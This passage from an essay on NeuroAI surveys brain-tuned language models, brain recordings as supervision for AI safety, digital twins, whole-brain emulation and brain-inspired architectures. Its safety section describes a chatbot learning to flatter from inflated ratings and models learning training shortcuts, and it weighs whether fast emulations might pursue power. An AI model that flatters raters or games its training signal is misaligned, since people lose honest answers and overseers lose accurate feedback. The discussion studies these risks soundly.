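The last column matters most to a developer, who would start from the original model. Brain-tuning was significantly better in four of the six settings, but Merlin and Toneva report that the original model remained stronger in some. The brain-tuned models could therefore have beaten the controls partly because the control training damaged the controls. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning model was.

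Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that fit to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence seems too strong. Word meanings account for much of why language models can predict brain activity, so training a model to hide whatever predicts the brain will probably also hide information about meaning. A model that loses this information should do worse on tests of meaning, whether or not resembling a brain is useful in itself. The shuffled recordings don't rule this out, because training on them doesn't make the control model hide that information. A better control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help to predict the brain. Merlin and Toneva also matched the models' word prediction only on text from the same chapter or stories, so the misaligned models could have become worse at predicting other kinds of text.

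### Brain data as supervision for safety

Developers usually train AI systems on what people write, choose or rate. Mineault and colleagues propose adding brain recordings to capture how people reach their decisions. They compare this to process supervision, in which developers reward a model for correct steps as well as a correct answer. A model trained only on answers may learn a shortcut that works in training but fails elsewhere.

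They expect recordings to be most useful where behaviour provides little information. Their examples include intent, malice, sycophancy, moral judgement and whether to trust someone. People also struggle to explain some of their skills, such as avoiding a car accident or sensing that a conversation is going badly.

Suppose a rater notices a mistake in a chatbot's answer but gives the answer a high mark because it is flattering. Training on that mark teaches the chatbot to flatter. If a brain recording could show that the rater had noticed the mistake, the developer could correct for the inflated mark.

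Mineault and colleagues suggest several ways to use brain recordings. A language model could predict a person's brain activity on a hard problem before writing its answer, much as reasoning models write out intermediate steps. A Go program could spend more time on moves that a player's brain activity suggests they considered. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration that tuning a model on brain data helps in a way directly relevant to safety.

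Brain recordings are hard to interpret. To build a detector for "noticed the mistake", researchers need recordings from moments when they already know that the person noticed, usually because the person said so. The detector would then have to work in a different situation, on people who are hiding what they noticed. Brain-tuning avoids the need for labels by predicting the whole pattern of activity. But a squared-error loss rewards a model mostly for predicting the largest changes in that pattern, and a judgement about trust may be a very small part of it.

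Richer behavioural data might also improve models without the need for brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which people judged how similar images were, and a teacher model trained on their answers produced many more such judgements. Vision models tuned on these judgements performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images and learned new categories from fewer examples.

### An attempt with moral judgements

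Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to apply brain-tuning to morality in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral or immoral each action was on a scale of 1 to 4. They tuned four language models (108 to 864 million parameters) on these recordings, on moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both.

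Adding the recordings did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS. The best version of one model, RoBERTa-large, got 91.4% of the main test questions right with the recordings and 91.8% without them. Tuning didn't significantly improve the models' ability to predict brain activity either. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

| Model | No tuning | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
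|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | not reported | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 |

The models also predicted activity in brain areas involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual areas, which the researchers included as a control. So even the untuned models' scores are weak evidence that those models captured anything about moral judgement.

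Karpov and colleagues call for more data, and Mineault and colleagues also suggest that there was too little. This is plausible, but the result doesn't show that more data would help. Moussa and colleagues first made their models fit the brain better and could then test whether the models had improved. Karpov and colleagues never achieved a better fit, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that matched people's brain activity more closely would make better moral judgements.

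### Later attempts and rewards from EEG

A more recent paper, *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026), focuses on reasoning instead of morality. It starts from evidence that language and reasoning are separable in the human brain. If so, recordings from language areas while people listen to stories may be the wrong data for teaching a model to reason, no matter how many hours are collected.

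Other researchers use brain signals as a reward. When someone sees a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is automatic, so a person can give feedback just by watching. Many earlier systems used it only as a yes-or-no signal, which discards the decoder's uncertainty, and many needed calibration for each user.

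*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested the idea on a robot arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. The robot's reward combined two parts:

reward = task reward + w · reward from EEG

where w sets how much the brain signal counts. The robot learned faster with the EEG signal, and at some values of w it also succeeded more often. The comparison was with a robot that received only the occasional task reward. An observer pressing a button might have helped just as much, so the result doesn't show that the feedback has to come from the brain. Steering a robot arm around obstacles is also much simpler than judging whether a long answer from a language model is honest.

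### When an hour of scanning beats an hour of feedback

Mineault and colleagues think collecting brain data could be worthwhile if the recordings contain something that behaviour can't reveal, or if they provide more information per dollar than behavioural data.

We can estimate the second case with some assumed prices. Suppose a rater costs $30 an hour and compares two chatbot answers every minute. Each comparison provides at most 1 bit, so the developer gets 60 bits an hour, or 2 bits per dollar. Now suppose the rater does the same work in an fMRI scanner that costs another $600 an hour. The total is $630, or 21 times as much, so each comparison must provide 21 bits to be equally good value. The rater's choice still provides 1 bit, and the brain recording has to supply the other 20:

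extra bits needed = (630 / 30 − 1) × 1 = 20

The 20 bits a minute have to be new to the developer and useful for training. The best fMRI result in Mineault and colleagues' survey of information transfer rates is 6.95 bits per second, or 417 bits a minute, about 20 times as much. But that rate doesn't show that the target is easy to reach, because it comes from decoding text, and the developer already has the text that the rater is reading.

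Twenty bits can distinguish about a million equally likely states of mind. A confidence rating on a four-point scale provides at most 2 bits, and a choice among eight reasons at most 3. A rater could give both by pressing two more buttons, without a scanner. On these assumptions, fMRI is a poor way to collect anything that people can report themselves.

A cheaper device would need to add less information to justify its cost. If an EEG cap raised the cost from $30 to $45 an hour, it would need to add only half a bit per comparison to justify the extra cost. Mineault and colleagues also doubt that fMRI can scale, because it needs special rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. They consider implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound better candidates.

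At the same prices, the roughly 48 hours of recordings used for the multi-participant model would cost about $30,000 to collect. Copying Llama 2 gave equal results on the two tasks after about ten hours on two graphics processors, or around $20 if each costs $1 an hour. The recordings and Llama 2 are both public, so a developer today pays for neither, but would have to pay for new scans to get more recordings.

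Scanning could still be a better choice than collecting ratings if people can't or won't report what a developer needs to know. In the flattery example, more ratings would only repeat the error. A detector that reliably revealed the error could be worth far more than $630 an hour, but nobody has yet shown that brain data can supervise a language model in this way.

### Thoughts that people wouldn't endorse

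Even a perfect recording would show what people think, which can differ from what they believe they should think. Suppose someone comparing two job applicants reacts to one applicant's name, notices the reaction and sets it aside. Their rating leaves out the bias, but the recording may contain both the bias and the effort to overcome it. A model tuned to predict the whole recording could learn the bias along with the final judgement.

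Error signals are convenient because they are automatic, but this also makes an observer's misjudgements more of a problem. If an observer mistakes a robot's sensible detour for an error, the robot receives a penalty from the EEG signal before the observer has had time to reconsider.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people favour their own family, political side, gender or race, and that copying the brain wholesale would copy such flaws. They recommend reproducing only selected properties, such as cooperation and the ability to understand other people's thoughts. But the recordings don't indicate which properties to select, so developers would have to ask people which of their reactions they endorse after reflection. Brain data could therefore supplement human feedback but not replace it.

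## Models that imitate brain activity, from digital twins to whole-brain emulation

A digital twin is meant only to reproduce brain activity, unlike a brain-tuned speech or language model. The most detailed twins so far cover parts of the mouse visual cortex and are built directly from recordings. Models of whole animals rely more on measurements of bodies and maps of which neurons connect to which. The most ambitious goal is whole-brain emulation, which some people have proposed as a safer route to powerful AI.

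### A twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that were watching videos. (A foundation model is a large model that people train once on a lot of data and then adapt to new uses.) The mice couldn't turn their heads, but they could walk on a treadmill and move their eyes. To deal with this, the twin adds two parts (the first two below) to the usual core and readouts:

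1. One part uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looks from the mouse's position.
2. Another turns running speed and pupil size into signals about the mouse's state.
3. The core combines the video with these signals and produces 512 features at each position in the picture. It has a memory, so the features also depend on earlier frames.
4. Each neuron's readout picks one position, (x, y), and takes a weighted sum of the features there.

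In simplified form, the prediction for one neuron is

predicted activity = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + w₅₁₂f₅₁₂(x, y)

All the neurons share the features, f, and each has only 514 numbers of its own (the 512 weights and the two coordinates).

The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the median correlation between predicted and recorded activity passed 0.65, after correction for noise. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data. A correlation of 0.65 means the twin explains only about 42% of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron.

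The twin learned only from natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots, noise patterns and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse was enough for predicted and recorded responses to reach a correlation above 0.55. The researchers also used the twin to repeat a classic experiment that finds which angle of edge or stripe each neuron responds to most strongly. For the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the angle found with the twin typically differed from the one measured in the mouse by 4 degrees.

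The readout weights also contained some information about anatomy. In a mouse whose brain other researchers later sliced and mapped, a neuron's weights correctly predicted which of four visual areas it belonged to 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and which of 11 cell types it was 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

The twin's results on new animals and new laboratory patterns are impressive. But it models only part of the visual system, in mice that watched without performing a task, and the new patterns did not include adversarial examples.

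### How accuracy grows with data

Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies of twins of the mouse and macaque visual cortex. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of recording time, t:

share of variance explained = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + c))

where a and c are constants fitted to the data. Rearranging gives

explained / unexplained = e^c · t^a

Suppose a is 1 and one hour of recording explains a third of the variance. Two hours then explain half, four hours two-thirds and eight hours 80%. In the middle of the curve, each doubling of the data adds about the same amount of accuracy, but near the top each doubling adds less.

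Mineault and colleagues estimate that explaining 80% of the variance would take 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4. A single session with modern electrodes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours. The recording estimates are a best case, because the test images resembled the training images.

The core needs far more data than the readouts, and a poor core limits accuracy however much researchers record from one neuron. In one dataset from mouse V1, a was 1.13 for the readouts and only 0.15 for the core. If both started at 50%, ten times as much data would take a readout to 93% of what its core allows, but would raise the core's own limit only to 59%. Researchers can get more data for a core by training it on recordings from many animals, as Wang and colleagues did.

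### Larger models of mice and people

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, tested how far this pattern continues, using recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions. They hid different parts of the data during training, so one model learned to predict neural activity from the video, earlier activity, other neurons or a mixture of these. The model also learned to predict the mouse's running speed and pupil movements from its neural activity.

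The table shows how a version with 5 million parameters improved with about 40 times as much data. The scores are correlations with single responses and are not corrected for noise, so they aren't comparable with the 0.65 above.

| What the model received | 8 sessions | 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier activity | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Earlier activity and video | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 |
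| Activity of 256 other neurons and video | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Larger models predicted neural activity better up to 80 million parameters, but a model with 300 million was hardly any better. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a lack of data now limits performance. They suggest that much larger datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as some researchers believe happened with language models. Their curves show only steady, modest gains.

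*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts human fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Three existing AI models turn these inputs into features, and a transformer combines the features to predict activity across the brain. The researchers trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. Accuracy again rose steadily with the logarithm of the training data, with no plateau.

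TRIBE v2 predicted the new people's average response, without any data from them, better than most of their own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest signals, its predictions had a correlation near 0.4 with the average, about twice that of the median person's scan. Outperforming a single person's scan is easier than it sounds, because the scan contains noise and individual quirks that averaging removes. After fine-tuning on at most an hour of data from each person, TRIBE v2 predicted each person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained only on that person's data.

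The researchers also ran classic brain-scanning experiments on the model instead of on people. When they showed it faces, places, bodies and written characters, it correctly predicted which brain areas respond to each. It also predicted more activity on the left side of the brain for sentences than for lists of words. The results of these experiments were already known, so a harder test would be to publish the model's prediction for a new experiment before scanning people to check it.

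In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta calls the model a digital twin and lists building better AI systems among its uses. The experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues don't test that use. Much of what TRIBE v2 represents comes from the three AI models inside it, so an engineer would need to show that the brain data added something useful to them.

Accurate predictions don't show how the brain produces its activity, either. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) addresses whether foundation models capture the process that generates brain data or are only one of many possible fits. A digital twin, like any network with a high similarity score, could fit the data without capturing that process.

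### What a twin could give AI engineers

Recordings contain the brain's responses only to the stimuli that the experimenters showed, but a digital twin can estimate the brain's response to any stimulus, as many times as an engineer likes, even after the animal has died. It can also combine recordings from animals that each supplied only a small part of the data.

Because the twin is an artificial network, an engineer can use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects each predicted response, which recordings alone don't allow. The engineer can also switch off its units to look for methods worth copying. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI system could use a twin of human perception to predict what a person will see or hear.

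However, a twin is likely to be least reliable on strange or misleading inputs, so engineers would still need new recordings to check its most interesting predictions. Twins have made neuroscience experiments cheaper, but none of the tests by Wang, Willeke or d'Ascoli and their colleagues used one to improve an AI system.

### Virtual rats and flies

All these twins treat the brain mainly as an observer. In a real animal, brain activity moves the body, and the movement changes what the animal senses next. Mineault and colleagues use the term "embodied digital twin" for a model that includes this loop, with a simulated body in a simulated world.

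Aldarondo and colleagues built a virtual rat by training an artificial network to control a detailed simulation of a rat's body and copy the movements of real rats. The network's internal activity closely resembled recordings from the circuits that control movement in real rats. This suggests that having to control the same kind of body can make a network more brain-like. It is weaker evidence for training on neural recordings, because the network was trained to copy movement and the recordings were used for comparison.

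Researchers have mapped the connectome of the adult fruit fly, which is the full set of connections between the about 140,000 neurons in its brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models built on this map cover the entire brain and have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do during feeding and grooming. These results show that wiring alone contains a lot of information about function, but they concern only a few behaviours. Most brain models also still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

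It is hard to decide when a virtual animal is good enough, because even an excellent model may fail to predict what one animal will do tomorrow. Small errors in a simulated brain can grow quickly, as they do in a weather forecast. Anthony Zador and others have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if a judge can't distinguish its behaviour from that of the real species. A virtual beaver would have to behave like beavers in general, including in surroundings it wasn't trained in.

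### Why a worm is still hard to simulate

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Four decades later, nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes several obstacles:

- **Missing properties.** A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how each responds to its inputs. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, had to estimate many electrical properties from other species.
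- **Signals outside the wiring.** In one experiment, researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel beyond their synapses.
- **Short, partial recordings.** A leading set of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two readings a second.
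- **Individual differences.** Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another.

The most complete recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid. Unlike OpenWorm, it feeds sensory information back to the neurons. It reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical, but not its other behaviours.

Another team, without using the wiring, trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps, or about 15 seconds. The team's scaling curve implies that reaching 180 steps, about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

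### From simulation to emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but would probably generate an invented answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would have the writer's memory of the event, or would report having none. By this standard, OmniMouse and TRIBE v2 are simulations.

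Emulating a whole human brain is a long way off. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at that level of detail would take up at least 2 trillion gigabytes.

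Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Researchers have already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and their wiring was not copied from any real person's brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a scale that rates such models by the measurements they are based on rather than by their number of neurons.

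A laboratory can take years to map a dead brain's structure by slicing and photographing it, but it has to record activity from a living brain in real time, without harming it. Researchers therefore hope to use worms, fish and flies to learn rules for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then apply those rules to people.

Earlier projects were too optimistic. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with about €1 billion over ten years and took on goals from an older Swiss project, Blue Brain. Several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder than expected, according to a companion essay to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

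### Would an emulation be safer than other AI?

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to think so, which Mineault and colleagues set out along with objections.

**People have long experience of understanding and predicting each other**, and an emulated person could understand us in return. But an emulation could run much faster than a human brain. At a thousand times normal speed, it would live through almost three years each day, and nobody has experience of predicting such a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an emulated person could modify their own mind and would be cut off from the rest of humanity.

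**An emulation would inherit human values.** Developers wouldn't have to specify those values or train them in. But human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power, which are more dangerous in someone who can think very fast. Choosing an admirable person to copy might not be enough, because identical twins can lead very different lives, and an emulation's life would differ from the original's much more. The argument also depends on the emulation's accuracy, since a model that merely talked like a kind person, as the diary model might, could lack the motives that make the person kind.

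**Progress would be slow and visible.** Emulation needs enormous investment in scanning and recording equipment, so governments and the public could see it coming and prepare. Bostrom's critics reply that partial or coarse models could speed up later work, including on other kinds of AI. Mapping the brain is only part of emulating it, but the cost of mapping was expected to keep progress slow, and that cost could fall abruptly. Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, but think newer methods using light microscopes might bring the cost below $1 billion within ten years.

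These objections don't show that emulation is a bad option, since it would only need to be safer than the alternatives. The essay on the harms of emulation research accepts that a finished emulation would be at least mostly aligned, meaning its goals would largely match human ones, but objects to the research needed to build one.

That distinction matters because Bostrom's first two reasons apply only to an accurate copy of a person. Before anyone can make one, researchers will produce many partial models, which would offer little of that protection but might still help developers build more capable AI. Accurate emulations may also come too late. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, discusses whether emulations could reduce the risks while people are first developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If the Allen Institute's estimate is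 right, they could do so only if such AI is also decades away.

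## Borrowing architectures and learning rules from the brain

Engineers can borrow a single idea from neuroscience without emulating a human brain, which may take decades. Supporters of NeuroAI often give four examples. The table shows when each idea appeared in AI and when researchers reported the matching finding about the brain.

| Idea | In AI | In neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1959 |
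| Temporal-difference learning | 1980s | 1997 |
| Experience replay | 1992 | 1994 |
| Attention | 2014 (translation) | 1998 (model of vision) |

Engineers did not train a network on neural recordings in any of these cases. Only convolutional networks clearly depended on recordings for the original idea, so this history is mostly evidence about general ideas from neuroscience.

### Convolutional networks and the cat's visual cortex

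In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. The cells they later called simple cells each responded to light in one small region of the view, and often had a neighbouring region where light reduced their firing. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used these findings to design a layered network called the neocognitron. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind with backpropagation in 1989 and used it to read handwritten digits.

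The engineers left out much of what the recordings had shown. The neuroscientist Sam Gershman, who argued in 2024 that ideas have flowed mostly from engineering to neuroscience, points out that Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied in size, shape and which eye they responded to. A convolutional layer instead applies the same detector at every position.

That departure from biology greatly reduced the number of weights the network had to learn. A detector covering 5 × 5 pixels has 25 weights. If a layer applies the same detector at 1,000 positions, it has only 25 weights to learn, compared with 25,000 if each position had its own detector. A more faithful copy of the cat's cortex would have been much harder to train with the data and computers of 1989.

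### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

A program that learns by trial and error often finds out whether a choice was good only many steps later. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed, lets the program learn from changes in its own predictions instead of waiting for the outcome. If V is the total reward the program expects from a given moment on, then after each step it calculates a prediction error:

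δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction, α, of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose that juice worth 1 always follows a bell, and γ is 1. At first the program predicts no reward, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions, the program predicts the juice when the bell rings. The juice then produces no error, and the error of 1 occurs at the bell instead, because nothing predicts the bell. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

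In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that neurons releasing dopamine follow much the same pattern as the error signal in temporal-difference learning. They fire in a burst at an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a signal predicts the reward, they fire at the signal instead, and they fall quiet if the expected reward doesn't come. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, cite that paper among the findings that inspired reinforcement learning, the broader field of learning from rewards. But it could not have inspired temporal-difference learning, which was already about a decade old in 1997.

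Experiments on animal behaviour are more likely to have inspired temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto knew these experiments well and wanted to explain them. But Gershman notes that they wrote about largely the same experiments in 1981 and 1990, and used the algorithm only in the later work. In between, they had worked out the structure of the engineering problem. This shows that the animal data weren't enough to produce the algorithm, though Sutton and Barto might not have found it without them.

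### Experience replay and the hippocampus

A network that learns from each experience once, in order, tends to adjust to its current situation and lose what it learned earlier. Experience replay avoids this by storing past steps, each with the situation, action, reward and what happened next. The network then trains on random samples of these steps, so it can reuse a rare event many times.

Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992. Two years later, Wilson and McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region essential for memory, tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the rat was exploring. DeepMind made experience replay famous in 2015 with a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind called the method biologically inspired, but Lin had developed it without the rat recordings. The resemblance is also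 loose, because the rat's hippocampus often replays events in sequence, while the Atari program drew its stored experiences at random.

### Attention in brains and transformers

A transformer works out how much each word in a text should draw on every other word. The network computes two lists of d numbers for each word, a query q and a key k. The weight that word i gives to word j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

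where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The weights for each word sum to 1. In "the dog slept because it was tired", a large weight from "it" to "dog" brings information about the dog into the network's activations for "it".

Engineers call this operation attention, but The Transmitter's essay on transformers explains that most cognitive neuroscientists use the word to mean selectively adjusting processing according to expectations or deliberate control. The operation is also awkward for neurons because it multiplies two sets of activations together, whereas most operations in a network multiply activations by weights.

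*The promise of NeuroAI*, an essay on a personal blog, traces the history of attention in machine learning. In 1998 neuroscientists proposed an attention-like mechanism to model how conspicuous parts of a scene stand out, but it didn't catch on in machine learning. In 2014 computer scientists were building translation networks that had to encode every sentence, however long, as a fixed-length list of numbers. They introduced attention so that the network could look back at the original words, without drawing on the 1998 work.

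The transformer, published in 2017, kept attention and dropped recurrence, the loops used in earlier language networks. The essay argues that engineers had kept recurrence partly because the brain has so much of it, and that it was making their networks worse. In a 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues nevertheless trace the transformer's attention to the principle that the cortex directs its resources to relevant inputs. Attention and the cortex may share that principle, but the problem of translating long sentences is enough to explain why engineers built attention.

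### Which way ideas flow

Gershman explains this pattern by arguing that, in general, researchers can't infer a computational principle directly from recordings, because they first need to know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists have usually got that knowledge from other fields. Models of efficient coding in the senses came from information theory, and the idea of spatial frequency in vision came from Fourier analysis.

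The Kalman filter, which *The promise of NeuroAI* also describes, fits the same pattern. It estimates something that keeps changing, such as a spacecraft's position, from a series of noisy measurements. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, and NASA engineers soon adapted it for navigation to the Moon. In 1995 cognitive scientists found that the filter predicted how people move their arms in the dark, and in 2007 neuroscientists proposed a circuit that could compute it.

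Gershman suggests that AI researchers look to the brain for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track, at least towards human-like intelligence. Recordings can therefore serve as a check on AI, but they have to test for a specific algorithm, as they did with dopamine, because overall similarity scores no longer track capability among the better networks.

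Zador and colleagues argue the opposite in their 2022 paper. They credit neuroscience with the artificial neuron, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, and say that AI research now builds mostly on decades-old findings. They call this a missed opportunity, because neuroscientists have learned a great deal since. Zador's co-authors include LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the engineers who built modern deep learning, so the disagreement isn't simply between neuroscientists and engineers.

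The artificial neuron is their best example. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts modelled neurons as simple logical units, and the networks behind nearly all current AI descend from that work. Gershman accepts that the brain loosely inspired such ideas. The disagreement is over whether neuroscience can still offer principles that engineers wouldn't find by themselves, and successes from before 1990 can't settle that.

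### Counting citations

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, published in The Transmitter in October 2026, Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used citations between papers to trace what each field takes from the other. Duarte found that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI. Classical concepts make up much of what AI takes from neuroscience, which supports the complaint that engineers rely on old findings.

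The Transmitter also published two commentaries that interpret the evidence differently. One argues that the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows a substantial influence. But because AI is growing so fast, the number of these papers can rise while their share of all AI papers falls. If they rose from 100 out of 10,000 to 500 out of 100,000, for example, their number would grow fivefold but their share would halve. The number is a better guide to whether the research is thriving, while the share better indicates how much AI as a whole depends on it.

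The other commentary argues that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience and suggests tracking the people who carried ideas between the fields. Someone trained in a neuroscience laboratory can bring a way of thinking to an AI company without citing anything, and an engineer who uses a convolutional network today has no particular reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel.

Citations can also exaggerate influence. DeepMind's 2015 paper cited research on the hippocampus for a method that Lin had already published. To tell whether an idea from neuroscience changed a design, someone has to reconstruct how the engineers arrived at the design, which is hard to do for thousands of papers.

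### The embodied Turing test

The 2022 paper also set the embodied Turing test, in which a virtual animal has to behave like the real species, as a goal for future work. Zador and colleagues think Turing's conversational test misses a more basic part of intelligence, the ability to perceive, move and cope with surprises. Evolution has been refining this ability for hundreds of millions of years, much longer than abstract thought. They expect that once AI matches animals' perception and movement, the remaining step to human-level intelligence will be considerably smaller.

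The test differs by species, so an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues suggest that developers work through the tests in roughly the order in which the abilities evolved. They would start with moving towards food and away from threats, which even worms can do, and then add abilities such as combining smell with sight, returning to a remembered place and handling objects. Neuroscientists already study worms, flies, fish, rodents and monkeys, so they could supply detailed knowledge of the circuits at each stage. Much of the work would be done in simulation, on a large computing platform that many laboratories share.

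The test measures only behaviour, so an artificial squirrel could pass without being built like a real one inside. This makes the test a fair way to compare approaches. If a network trained on vast amounts of video and simulated practice passed before one based on real brain circuits, that would be evidence against the research programme behind the test.

### Three gaps and the state of AI in 2026

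The later paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. In it, Zador and colleagues identify three gaps in current AI that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close.

| Gap | Proposed remedies from neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Acting in the physical world | Design the body and its controller together; learn by predicting the results of actions |
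| Limited and brittle learning | Memory systems that work at different speeds; signals that control when to learn; fast reflexes beneath slower planning |
| Heavy use of energy and data | Compute only when a signal arrives; keep memory and processing in the same place |

Robots still lag far behind animals at physical tasks. Zador and colleagues observe that the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They blame this partly on robots being rigid and having their bodies and control systems designed by separate teams. In animals, tendons store and release energy with little input from the brain, and a human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre.

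Robots have nevertheless improved a lot in narrower tasks. As the paper acknowledges, legged robots can now apply what they have learned to natural terrain, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning race drones at the level of human champions. Ordinary machine learning can therefore produce fast, skilled movement, though a racecourse is far more predictable than a kitchen.

**The learning gap** is that most deployed models stop learning after training. They can use new information if given documents to search or a longer text to work from, but they don't learn it permanently. The proposed remedy draws on the hippocampus, which stores individual episodes quickly, and the cortex, which learns slowly. Replay during sleep gradually transfers memories from the hippocampus to the cortex, so the brain can learn something new without overwriting what it already knows.

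The remedy for brittleness is to combine fast and slow control. When you turn your head, a reflex steadies your gaze in about 10 milliseconds. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours to days. A robot could similarly have simple reflexes with proven safety limits and a slower learning system that adjusts them.

Brittleness is now a much weaker criticism of language models than of robots. Zador and colleagues accept that the best models handle ambiguous and oddly worded questions very well. They also write that a model making something up has no internal signal that anything is wrong, which seems too strong, since Kadavath et al. (2022) found that large language models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be right.

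**The energy gap** depends on what we count. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, starts with a person talking at 200 words a minute with a brain that uses 20 watts:

20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word

Language models on modern chips use less than that. They manage it largely by answering many people at once, because moving a model's weights out of memory takes a lot of energy and a group of requests can share the cost. In simplified form,

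energy per token = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests processed together, k is the cost of loading the weights and m is the extra cost of each request. If k is 9 and m is 1, a single request costs 10 units per token, while each of nine requests together costs only 2. A robot running its own model can't share the cost in this way, so the brain's efficiency is a more relevant example for robots than for chatbots.

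Training still takes a lot of energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, or roughly 22 megawatt-hours at 100 watts. The 50 gigawatt-hours for a frontier model is about 2,300 times as much. However, developers can copy a trained model for everyone who uses it, and 50 gigawatt-hours spread over 100 million users is half a kilowatt-hour each.

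Chips that compute only when a signal arrives, such as Intel's Loihi 2, can save substantial energy on suitable tasks, but today's large models aren't designed for them. The workshop paper's long-term goal is a supercomputer that matches today's large clusters while using less than a kilowatt. The paper's timeline for such goals is 10 to 20 years, so the programme's biggest promises won't be tested soon.

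### The bitter lesson

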